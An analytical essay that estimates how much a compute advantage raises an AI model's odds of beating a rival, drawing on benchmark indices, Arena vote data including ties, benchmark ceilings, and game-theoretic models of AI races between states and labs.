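A regression on one benchmark can only compare models that are neither hopeless nor nearly perfect on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to cover a wider range. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI publishes for each model. They assume that

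score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability (not its compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is Truong and colleagues' formula for one question, with a whole benchmark in its place. Easy benchmarks link the older models and hard ones the newer models, much as a chain of games links players who never meet.

Estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though the fit uses neither compute nor release dates. This supports logarithmic returns more strongly than a regression that assumes them would. The evidence for logistic luck is weaker, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores just as well as the S-shaped curve.

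To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e. The exponent r for any benchmark is this number multiplied by the benchmark's slope α. They set α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense, so r is 0.17 on that test. The estimates for the individual generations were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low figure, which came from Llama 3.1. They had only four models from each generation.

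The published index uses a different scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Every benchmark has its own slope, so an index point adds a different amount to the log-odds of a model's expected score on each one. It adds 0.08 on WeirdML, which tests machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

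In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. This two-point lead implies odds of 1.17:1 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 1.5:1 on one with ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but the units are arbitrary. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, measured by how long people take to do them.

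The Llama slope can be converted from Ho and colleagues' units into index points using the two models that fix the index's scale. These models are 20 points apart on the index and 0.7 to 0.8 apart in Ho and colleagues' units, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The slope is then about 9 to 11 index points per tenfold increase in compute, which gives an r of 0.3 to 0.4 on WeirdML and 0.8 to 1.0 on ARC-AGI. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI has changed its fitting method and added models and benchmarks since the paper was published. It also assumes that a slope measured on Llama models up to 2024 applies to the much stronger models now tested on WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

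### Compute in human standard deviations

Skill can also be measured by how much people differ from one another. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute improves an AI system by slightly more than one standard deviation of skill within a human profession, "with huge error bars". Moving from the middle of a profession to one standard deviation above it means overtaking about a third of the profession. The estimate assumes that the same tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast.

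The estimate comes mainly from exam scores. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the law-school admission test, 1.0 on the quantitative part of a graduate admission test and 0.5 on the SAT, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, probably with about ten times the effective compute. Redwood Research also considers AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, which seems to have gained two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, though perhaps closer to one without search.

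This estimate is in standard deviations of skill, so we can convert it to r only for an activity where we know how often better people beat worse ones. If one standard deviation among players of some game were worth 200 Elo points, a gain of 1 to 1.2 standard deviations would imply an r of 0.5 to 0.6. If it were worth 400 points, the same gain would be twice as decisive, with an r of 1.0 to 1.2.

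### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the estimates for training compute. Each percentage is the chance that the model with more compute solved a question, given that only one of the two models did. In the rows from the index and from Ho and colleagues, a whole benchmark counts as one question.

| Source of the slope | Benchmark | r | With 2x compute | With 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
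| Epoch AI's scores for Llama 3.1 | MATH Level 5 | 0.27 | 55% | 65% |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | MMLU-Pro | 0.34 | 56% | 69% |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers' smaller models | MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 58% | 75% |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers' larger models | MMLU-Pro | 0.20 | 54% | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama models | WinoGrande | 0.17 | 53% | 60% |
| Ho and colleagues, all models | WinoGrande | 0.22 | 54% | 62% |
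| Index, with the Llama slope | WeirdML | 0.3–0.4 | 56–57% | 68–71% |
| Index, with the Llama slope | ARC-AGI | 0.8–1.0 | 64–67% | 87–92% |

Slope estimates that ignore release dates are biased upward, including those from Arena ratings. When Ho and colleagues fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, r on WinoGrande rose from 0.17 to 0.22, an increase they expected. In a separate regression that included release dates, capability rose by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, as much as it would from a 20-fold increase in compute. This implies a slope of 0.37 / ln 20, or about 0.12. Ho and colleagues trust that regression less than the comparison within families because compute and methods improved together.

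Models trained with similar compute can score very differently on MATH Level 5, according to Epoch AI's data. The April 2024 version of Llama 3 70B solved 22% of the problems, and the 3.1 version, released three months later with the same estimated training compute, solved 39%. At the Llama 3.1 slope, a gain that large would take about 20 times the compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released that September, solved 58% with almost the same compute. Mertens and colleagues' three periods each last most of a year, so improvements within a period could still inflate their slope. When they used quarters or a monthly trend instead, the shares of variation they attribute to compute and to developers barely changed.

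**Distance from the frontier.** In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute was less than half as decisive among large models as among small ones. Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern on MATH Level 5, where r falls from 0.34 between the 8B and 70B models to 0.16 between the 70B and 405B models. A single slope for all model sizes may therefore overstate how decisive compute is between the leading developers. Part of this fall could come from the test, because its mix of question difficulties affects the slope differently at different scores.

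**Choice of benchmark.** The benchmark matters more than either of these. The index uses the same capability scores for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but r is 2.6 times as high on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a measure of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If WeirdML's slope is lower only because its tasks vary more, compute could be equally decisive on individual questions from both tests, with WeirdML's average hiding more of the effect. If ARC-AGI's puzzles also have higher discrimination, compute is more decisive on those puzzles. Average scores can't separate these explanations, but results on individual questions could.

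A single capability score also hides differences between subjects. On Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 points in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Astra would therefore be the underdog in a contest that depended mainly on programming, even though its overall index is higher.

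## Ties and ceilings in comparisons of language models

Two language models often answer an easy prompt equally well. If a rating system counts such a tie as half a win for each, it moves their ratings closer together and makes compute look less decisive, as draws do in chess.

### A 17-point gap with 2.1:1 odds

Suppose one model solves 95% of the questions on a test, another solves 90%, and their failures are independent. Both succeed on 85.5% of the questions and both fail on 0.5%, so they tie on 86%. Only the stronger model solves 9.5%, and only the weaker one solves the remaining 4.5%.

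If ties count as half wins, the stronger model scores 9.5% plus half of 86%, or 52.5%, which is a lead of 17 Elo points. On the decisive questions, which only one model solves, its odds of winning are 9.5 to 4.5, or 2.1 to 1, which is a lead of 130 points. If it had ten times the weaker model's compute, r would be 0.04 with ties counted as half wins and 0.32 on the decisive questions alone.

The table keeps the decisive odds at 2.1:1 and varies how hard the questions are.

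| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Ties | Elo gap by score | Elo gap on decisive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 97% | 4 | 130 |
| 10% | 19% | 75% | 31 | 130 |
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 63 | 130 |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 17 | 130 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 2 | 130 |

A test that is far too hard obscures the gap between models almost as much as one that is far too easy. Even in the middle row, the score reflects less than half of that gap.

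Real models' failures aren't independent, because some questions are hard for every model. This raises the decisive odds but doesn't affect the gap by score, which depends only on the difference between the two success rates. If the two models in the example tied on 91% of questions instead of 86%, the stronger one alone would solve 7% and the weaker one alone 2%, for odds of 3.5:1. Calculating the decisive odds therefore requires both models' results on each question, not just their total scores.

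Ties also increase the number of questions needed to detect a gap. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that a comparison needs about 2.63/δ² decisive judgments for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, where δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. In the original example, the stronger model wins 68% of decisive questions, so about 80 decisive questions would be enough, but it would take about 590 questions in total to get them.

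### Votes without a winner

Arena's voters choose no winner more than a third of the time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad". Both rates were lower on a small site that ran for four days in October 2026, partly at a research conference. *RSI Arena* (2026) counted 1,291 votes from visitors who had taken long enough to read both answers. Of those votes, 12% were ties and 10% were "both are bad".

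Researchers agree more about how to treat ties than about how to treat "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of vote as half a win for each model. Moondra and colleagues treat ties the same way but discard "both are bad" votes, while *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) keeps those votes as a separate outcome.

This choice strongly affects r. In Chen and colleagues' data, when two models' ratings differed by at least 20 points, the stronger one won about two-thirds of the decisive votes. The table combines those 2:1 odds with the overall shares of ties and "both are bad" votes. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which the stronger model had ten times the compute of the weaker one.

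| Treatment of votes without a winner | Elo gap | r |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds count as half a win each | 76 | 0.19 |
| Both kinds count as draws in Rao and Kupper's model | 88 | 0.22 |
| Ties count as half a win each, "both are bad" is left out | 92 | 0.23 |
| Both kinds are left out, or count as draws in Davidson's model | 120 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues also calculated ratings without any ties and found a correlation of 0.999 with their main ratings, so the order of the models and their relative spacing hardly changed. But a correlation stays the same if every gap grows by the same factor, so it can't show whether ties have compressed the whole scale. If they have, an r estimated from the ratings could be much too low even if the ranking is excellent.

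Dividing the score-based exponent by the share of votes that chose a winner, 64%, roughly corrects for ties. For the Gemma 3 models, this raises r from 0.12 to 0.19, close to the 0.21 from direct matches between Llama 2 models, whose published win rates probably leave out ties. The correction assumes that voters chose a winner as often in 2026 as in 2023 and 2024.

That assumption may be wrong, because voters' habits change. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that developers keep fixed, such as dated versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Most of the increase came from a fall in the share of decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed level. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

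A rating gap can therefore shrink even when neither the models nor voters' preferences between them have changed. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, about the drop that Chen and colleagues measured over those months. The stronger model's lead then falls from 83 Elo points to 66. Its decisive odds stay at 2:1, so they measure skill better in this case.

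### What causes a tie

One proposal gives ties their own parameter, as Davidson's and Rao and Kupper's models do in chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* lists such models among recent alternatives to the usual fit. A more flexible version lets the parameter differ between pairs of language models, since two that give similar answers may tie unusually often.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw often reflects an easy prompt rather than two equal models. They studied three sets of Arena votes, covering ordinary chat, web search and questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings so far. Their predictions usually improved when they did not update the ratings after a draw. With Bradley–Terry ratings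 for search, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

In the same study, GPT-4.1 labeled 3,000 chat prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be draws, and a rating gap measured on those prompts would be about a fifth smaller. Prompts of moderate difficulty produced about as many draws as hard ones.

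The evidence that draws have little to do with equal skill is weaker. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that the draw rate barely depended on the rating gap, except in the most unequal tenth of pairings, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely. But Davidson's model also predicts only a small effect. If equally skilled language models draw 36% of the time, it predicts a draw rate of 35% when one is twice as likely to win as the other, and 31% when one is four times as likely. Lee found that draws are concentrated among closely matched models, so both the prompt and the gap in skill probably affect the draw rate.

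Better predictions of who will win also don't settle how to estimate r, because they depend mostly on the order of the ratings, while r depends on the distances between them. In addition, draws were so common in this study that they must include "both are bad" votes, which are weak evidence that a prompt was easy.

### Rating gaps on harder prompts

If easy prompts caused most of the compression in Arena's ratings, the gaps between models should be much wider on hard prompts. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the category LMSYS created to test models on such prompts. The table compares Arena's ratings on November 22, 2026 for all prompts, hard prompts, and software and IT prompts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in all three.

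| Measure | All prompts | Hard prompts | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 9.2 million | 4.5 million | 3.1 million |
| First place to tenth | 26 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| First place to fifteenth | 34 points | 31 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 points | 88 points | 78 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon to Granite 4.1 8B | 222 points | 227 points | 197 points |

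The gaps between models are almost the same on hard prompts as on all prompts, and narrower on software prompts. Even Granite 4.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, has an expected score of 21% against the leader on hard prompts. Restricting the comparison to either category would do little to raise the estimate of r.

This could be because Arena's hard prompts aren't very hard for current models. Nearly half of all votes are in this category, so its prompts can't all be exceptionally hard. On harder prompts, voters may also choose "both are bad" instead of "tie", which compresses the gap just as a tie does if the fit treats the two alike. Or voters may find it harder to tell which answer is right. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the share of each kind of vote in each category would help.

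In November 2025, LMArena introduced a more selective category limited to the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models on expert and general prompts, and recommends the expert prompts for telling the leading models apart. A category can separate models by changing their order as well as by widening the gaps between them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are in the top 15 on the software prompts, but neither is on the list for all prompts.

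Gaps can be much larger when people judge longer pieces of work. *DSArena* (2026) asked people to compare reports from AI agents that had analysed data. After 2,038 votes, Claude Opus 5 was rated 1,858, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,725 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,640. Opus 5's 133-point lead implies odds of 2.2:1, compared with 1.04:1 for the seven-point lead at the top of Arena's chat ratings. The two sites tested different models, so the type of task may not explain all of the difference. The gap at the top was modest for building web pages, where users can see whether the result works. On December 4, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led Arena's ratings for this task with 1,854 points, 18 ahead of the next model.

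### Ceilings that belong to the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Saturation is only weak evidence that their skill has stopped growing, because a harder test may still separate them easily.

Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, rose from near zero to over 70% within eight months. When the test launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

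In March, the test was so hard that two models of very different skill would have scored less than one percentage point apart. By November, it separated the leading models well. This progress does not show in Arena's everyday chat votes, which put Fable 5.2 just below an older Claude model.

Whether a model reaches a benchmark's ceiling can depend on how testers run the benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A better successor couldn't improve on that score, but it could gain almost 30 percentage points on the standard setup.

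Testers can also remove a ceiling by making tasks longer. A task might require 20 correct steps in a row, each as hard as one of the questions that the two models in the earlier example solve 95% and 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the stronger model completes 36% of these tasks and the weaker one 12%. The gap by score grows from 17 Elo points to 84, and the decisive odds rise from 2.1:1 to 4:1, even though neither model has become more skilled.

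### When a small gap is real

Whether to correct for ties depends on what the estimate of r is for. If it is meant to measure the models' skill on demanding work, ties on easy prompts are an artefact of the test. But if the contest consists of easy prompts and users are happy with either answer, a small gap accurately reflects how little the stronger model's advantage matters to them.

The market for everyday chat may be close to this second case. Arena recommends DeepSeek-V4-Flash for "solid performance at 1/100th the price". It is rated 91 points below the leader, so its expected score against the leader is 37%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs a tenth as much as the leader and has an expected score of 43%. Many customers would sensibly choose a cheaper model, even if the leader is far better at problems they never ask about. In such a market, correcting the ratings for ties would exaggerate how many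 customers a lead in compute could win.

The same small gap may matter a lot to a company that sends a model a million requests. If one model fails on 5% of requests and another on 10%, the better model avoids 50,000 failures. Avoiding them is worth little if an employee can fix each one in seconds, but a great deal if each one interrupts a production line. The company's choice depends on the cost of failures, which neither the 17-point gap nor the 130-point gap measures.

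Users may also fail to notice extra skill that does benefit them. A visitor who compares two pieces of code without running them might vote for a tie even though one contains a serious error that would matter when someone used the code. Arena found a related problem in one of its scores for AI agents, which had hidden the fact that the newest models needed fewer corrections from users. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the new definition of the score, which Arena adopted in September.

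Even a real ceiling may not last, because people come to expect more, and an improvement they don't need when it arrives can become the minimum they accept a year later. In Chen and colleagues' data, an average model from August 2024 would have an expected score of 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Harder questions don't explain this trend, because voters also became harsher about unchanged models on easy English prompts.

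## The decisiveness that formal models of the AI race assume

Theorists who model an AI race have to choose how much a lead improves the odds of winning. Three recent models use logistic odds, so we can convert their parameters to r if we know how much compute corresponds to one unit of lead. But none of them measures the lead in units of compute. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure it relative to the cost of safety, and Gan measures it in months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a general gap in capability.

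Two measured exponents are useful reference points. One is roughly 0.3, close to the 0.34 that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. The other is 1.25, the slope for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with a random capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The contest uses Hirshleifer's difference form, with performance in place of effort, so state 1's odds of winning are e^(m(k1 − k2)), where m is the decisiveness parameter.

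The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the states.

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which each state cuts safety to get ahead. States that know they are far apart have less to gain by cutting safety. When each state knows only its own capability, weak states are the main danger because they expect to be behind, cut safety to compensate, and sometimes win.

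The value of m determines which danger is greater. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge makes a disaster less likely when m is below 6 and more likely when it is above. As m falls, states that know they are in a close race raise their safety quickly, because cutting safety improves their chances much less than it did at higher m. States that can't see their rival's capability respond more slowly, because the typical gap between two states is large enough that a small change in m barely affects who wins. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made m infinite, so the state with the better performance always won. Their warning about public knowledge therefore depended partly on an extreme value of m.

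Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both dangers in the Cold War. President Eisenhower gave the US satellite program a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Once the US saw how advanced its rival was, it hurried to launch its own satellite and did so within four months. In the missile race, secrecy led the US to believe it was far behind. By 1961 it had built 40 intercontinental missiles, and then learned the Soviet Union had only four.

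Emery-Xu and colleagues give no way to calculate m from data and acknowledge that "quantifying this parameter is difficult". They suggest judging it from how certain the participants are about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which they take as a sign of low decisiveness. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, so they infer that decisiveness had risen. This method might rank races by decisiveness, but it can't produce a value for m. Physicists could also agree on how much uranium a bomb needs without knowing how much a lead in resources would improve a side's odds of winning.

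The model does supply a unit, however, because going from full safety to none adds exactly 1 to a state's performance and multiplies its odds by e^m. Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, and that giving up all safety helps a state as much as F times the compute would. Its odds then rise by a factor of F^r, so

m = r ln F

We can also work out how much safety two equally capable states would choose if they knew they were equal. If both choose s, winning is worth ηs more than losing. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, for a gain of ηsm/4 per unit of safety. The cost is 1/2 per unit, because the state wins half the time and its technology is then less likely to work. The gain and the cost are equal when

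s = 2/(ηm)

If this is above 1, both states choose full safety. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster with η = 0.9.

| Giving up all safety is worth | m if r = 0.3 | Disaster if r = 0.3 | m if r = 1.25 | Disaster if r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x the compute | 0.2 | 0% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 10x the compute | 0.7 | 0% | 2.9 | 23% |
| 100x the compute | 1.4 | 0% | 5.8 | 61% |

Every value of m in the table is below 6, so public knowledge would make the race safer, or at least no more dangerous, at either exponent. For m to exceed 6, giving up all safety would have to be worth more than about 120 times the compute at r = 1.25, or almost 500 million times at r = 0.3. The threshold of 6 would change with a different level of enmity or spread of capabilities. The choice of exponent matters more for whether equal rivals cut safety at all. At r = 0.3 they don't, even when giving up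 all safety is worth a hundredfold increase in compute.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when two rival states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant areas. If both states race or both pause, the leading state's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the amount of noise. They plot their results for σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

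If Δ were the natural logarithm of the compute ratio, the odds would be (C1/C2)^(1/σ), so the exponent r would be 10 or 5. A state with twice its rival's compute would then have 1,024:1 or 32:1 odds of winning. Even the lower exponent is four times the exponent for Hex.

But Roussel and colleagues don't say that Δ is measured in log compute. Δ combines computing power, research progress and GDP, and they give it no unit. If one unit of Δ meant a hundredfold lead in compute, the same values of σ would imply an r of 2.2 or 1.1. They also offer no way to estimate σ from data. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always wins, so in practice σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. This is why it can be compared with the noise in a Tullock contest.

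Their model also depends on the harm from losing control of superintelligence, C, and on the advantage from racing. C is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. A state that races gains 0.15 units of capability relative to a rival that pauses, but accepts a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. If the two states are otherwise equally capable, the odds that the racing state wins are therefore e^(0.15/σ) to 1.

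The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and assumes that losing the race is worth nothing. The last two rows use the values of σ that would match the measured exponents if Δ were expressed in log compute.

| σ | r, if Δ is in log compute | Odds from racing while the rival pauses | Cost that makes a joint pause stable | Cost that makes a state pause even if its rival races |
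|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5:1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.1:1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2:1 | any | any |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.05:1 | any | any |

At σ = 0.1, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. At either measured exponent, equal rivals would pause even if losing control were no worse than losing the race, because racing would hardly improve their odds. When the states are unequal, the weaker one has more reason to race. At r = 1.25, a state far behind could choose to race, but only if C were below about 0.17.

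This result depends heavily on the assumption that racing gives only a small advantage. If Δ is in log compute, 0.15 units is equivalent to only 16% more compute, which seems far too little for a state that keeps working while its rival stops. If racing were instead equivalent to having ten times the compute, then at r = 1.25 a joint pause would be stable only if C were above 2.1, and a state would pause against a racing rival only if C were above 47. At r = 0.3, those thresholds would fall to 0.7 and 1.8.

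A lower exponent therefore strengthens the paper's main conclusion that pausing can be in a state's own interest, especially for a state that doesn't trust its rival. If compute is as decisive as it is in Hex, such a state would pause only if it thought losing control was many times worse than losing the race.

### A lead measured in months

Gan comes closest to providing a link to compute. Three labs compete for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The odds between any two labs depend on their arrival dates:

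odds = e^(κ × months of lead)

Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month. A six-month lead therefore gives odds of 1.57:1, or a 61% chance of winning against one rival, and a one-year lead gives odds of 2.5:1.

Compute in the model doubles every six months. If a lab with twice its rival's compute arrived six months earlier, the exponent would be

r = 6κ / ln 2 = 0.65

The model's own equations give a somewhat lower value. Halving a lab's research compute delays its arrival by 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1, rather than by six. The delay is shorter because compute keeps growing, so the slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. Using 4.1 months in the formula gives r = 0.44.

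We can also calculate the local exponent at any arrival date. If compute grows at rate g, research capacity at rate γ, and a lab arrives after T months, then

r(T) = (κ/g) × (1 − e^(−γT))

In Gan's calibration, g is ln 2/6 and γ is ln 2/12. The exponent is 0.42 for a lab that arrives after 18 months and rises toward an upper limit of 0.65 as arrival gets later.

These values are close to some of the measured exponents, but they aren't further evidence for them. As mentioned earlier, Gan fitted κ to an assumed pace of racing, at which labs spend half their compute on capability research. At that level of spending, delaying arrival by one month would reduce the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by 0.0825. A lab will keep racing at that pace only if an extra month of speed is worth enough to it. Gan's condition is

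0.0825 = 3 × 0.0025 + κ × 2 × 0.5

The first term on the right is the monthly discount rate of 0.25% multiplied by the number of labs, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates. The second term is the value to a lab of improving its odds of beating two rivals to a prize that makes up half the industry's value. The discount term is only 0.0075, so the contest term has to make up the remaining 0.075.

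The fitted κ therefore depends on assumptions that have little to do with how much compute helps a lab win. The table changes one assumption at a time and converts the refitted κ using the upper-limit formula.

| Assumption | Fitted κ per month | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main calibration | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| Labs spend 25% of compute on research | 0.061 | 0.53 |
| Labs spend 75% of compute on research | 0.082 | 0.71 |
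| The period lasts 36 months at full speed | 0.096 | 0.83 |
| The prize is 25% of the industry's value | 0.150 | 1.30 |
| The prize is 75% of the industry's value | 0.050 | 0.43 |
| Catastrophe at full speed has a 25% chance, not 75% | 0.010 | 0.08 |

In the last row, where AI is less dangerous, the fitted exponent falls to about an eighth of its original value, because a weaker contest is then enough to explain why labs accept the danger. But less dangerous AI would not make a lab with twice the compute less likely to beat its rival. Gan's κ is an estimate of how much labs would have to care about a lead to behave as the scenario assumes. Measuring how decisive a lead is would require records of how often labs with a given head start went on to lead the market, which Gan doesn't use.

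Gan's results for half and double the original κ correspond to exponents of about 0.32 and 1.3, again using the upper-limit formula. At the lower value, labs use 8% of their compute for research and take 29 months instead of 18. At the higher value, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months.

The argument for a common limit on research holds at either exponent. The limit that maximizes the labs' joint payoff lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%, compared with 49% and 81% for races at half and double the original κ. At an exponent of 0.3, however, an 18-month race requires something else to make the labs hurry.

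### How far firms go before stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use similar odds in a model where two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. In one of their examples, the ratio of the firms' market shares is e^(γ × lead), where the lead is how much longer one firm advances than the other. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Gan's model.) They choose values of γ for illustration, don't specify the unit of time, and give no way to estimate γ from data.

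If the unit were a year and compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, r would be γ/1.39. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the latest date at which either stops in one set of their parameters is

T = ln((0.3 + γ/2)/0.2) / 0.4

This gives a stopping time of 2.3 years at r = 0.3 and 4.4 years at r = 1.25. For γ below about 1.8, which corresponds to r below about 1.3, Fudenberg and Koh plot an equilibrium in which both firms continue until that time and stop together. The hazard grows as the technology advances, so the probability of disaster before they stop is 54% at r = 0.3 and 91% at r = 1.25.

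## From a match between two models to a race between developers

A measured exponent gives the odds in a single game, vote or question. A race between developers may instead depend on thousands of comparisons, or on which developer reaches some capability first. Luck also affects a race before the models are compared, while developers are still building them.

### One answer, many contests or first arrival

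Suppose a model with twice its rival's compute has a 60% chance of winning each contest, so r is 0.58. If the prize goes to the model that wins most of 101 independent contests, the stronger model will win 60.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. It loses the series only if it wins 50 or fewer, about two standard deviations below the average, so its chance of winning the series is about 98%.

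| Contests in the series | Stronger model's chance of winning the series | Odds | r for the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5:1 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 75% | 3.1:1 | 1.6 |
| 31 | 87% | 6.8:1 | 2.8 |
| 101 | 98% | 46:1 | 5.5 |

The exponent r rises roughly with the square root of the number of contests. For the same two models, r is 0.58 when a user asks one question and 5.5 when a company tries both on 101 tasks.

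The calculation depends on the contests being independent. Suppose the stronger model wins 80% of contests in mathematics but only 40% in writing, and half of customers need mathematics while the other half need writing. It wins 60% of contests overall. But if every customer runs 101 tests in their own field and chooses the model that wins the majority, the stronger model gets nearly all the mathematics customers and about 2% of the writing customers, or 51% in total, so longer testing almost erases its advantage.

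When the prize goes to the first developer to reach some capability, the value of a compute lead depends on how much time it saves relative to the random variation in arrival dates. Under the estimates cited earlier, the compute used in large training runs doubles every nine months and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so effective compute doubles every 4.2 months. A developer with twice its rival's compute and equally good methods would therefore expect to reach each milestone 4.2 months earlier.

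If luck gives each developer's arrival date a standard deviation of three months, the developer with more compute arrives first 84% of the time, and r is 2.4. If the standard deviation is a year, that developer arrives first 60% of the time, and r is 0.58. A chat leaderboard provides no evidence about which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

### Luck in development

Longer testing shows more reliably which of two finished models is better, but it can't change which developer built the better one. The developer with less compute may have built it by finding better data or a better training method.

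Suppose a model's skill is a ln(MC), where C is its compute and M is how efficiently its developer used that compute. Model 1 is better than model 2 if

ln(C1/C2) > ln(M2/M1)

The slope a cancels because it multiplies both sides. So if the prize goes to whoever has the better model, r depends on how much efficiency varies between models, not on the luck in a single comparison.

The 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency gives an estimate of that variation. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a normal distribution, these percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is

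σ = ln 41 / 2.56 = 1.45

The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of 1.45 × √2 = 2.05. A developer with twice its rival's compute then has the better model with probability

p = Φ(ln 2 / 2.05) = Φ(0.34) = 63%

This means odds of 1.7:1, so the exponent r is 0.78, more than twice the 0.34 that the same regression gives for a single question. (A logistic distribution with the same standard deviation would give 0.89, because it has a higher peak.)

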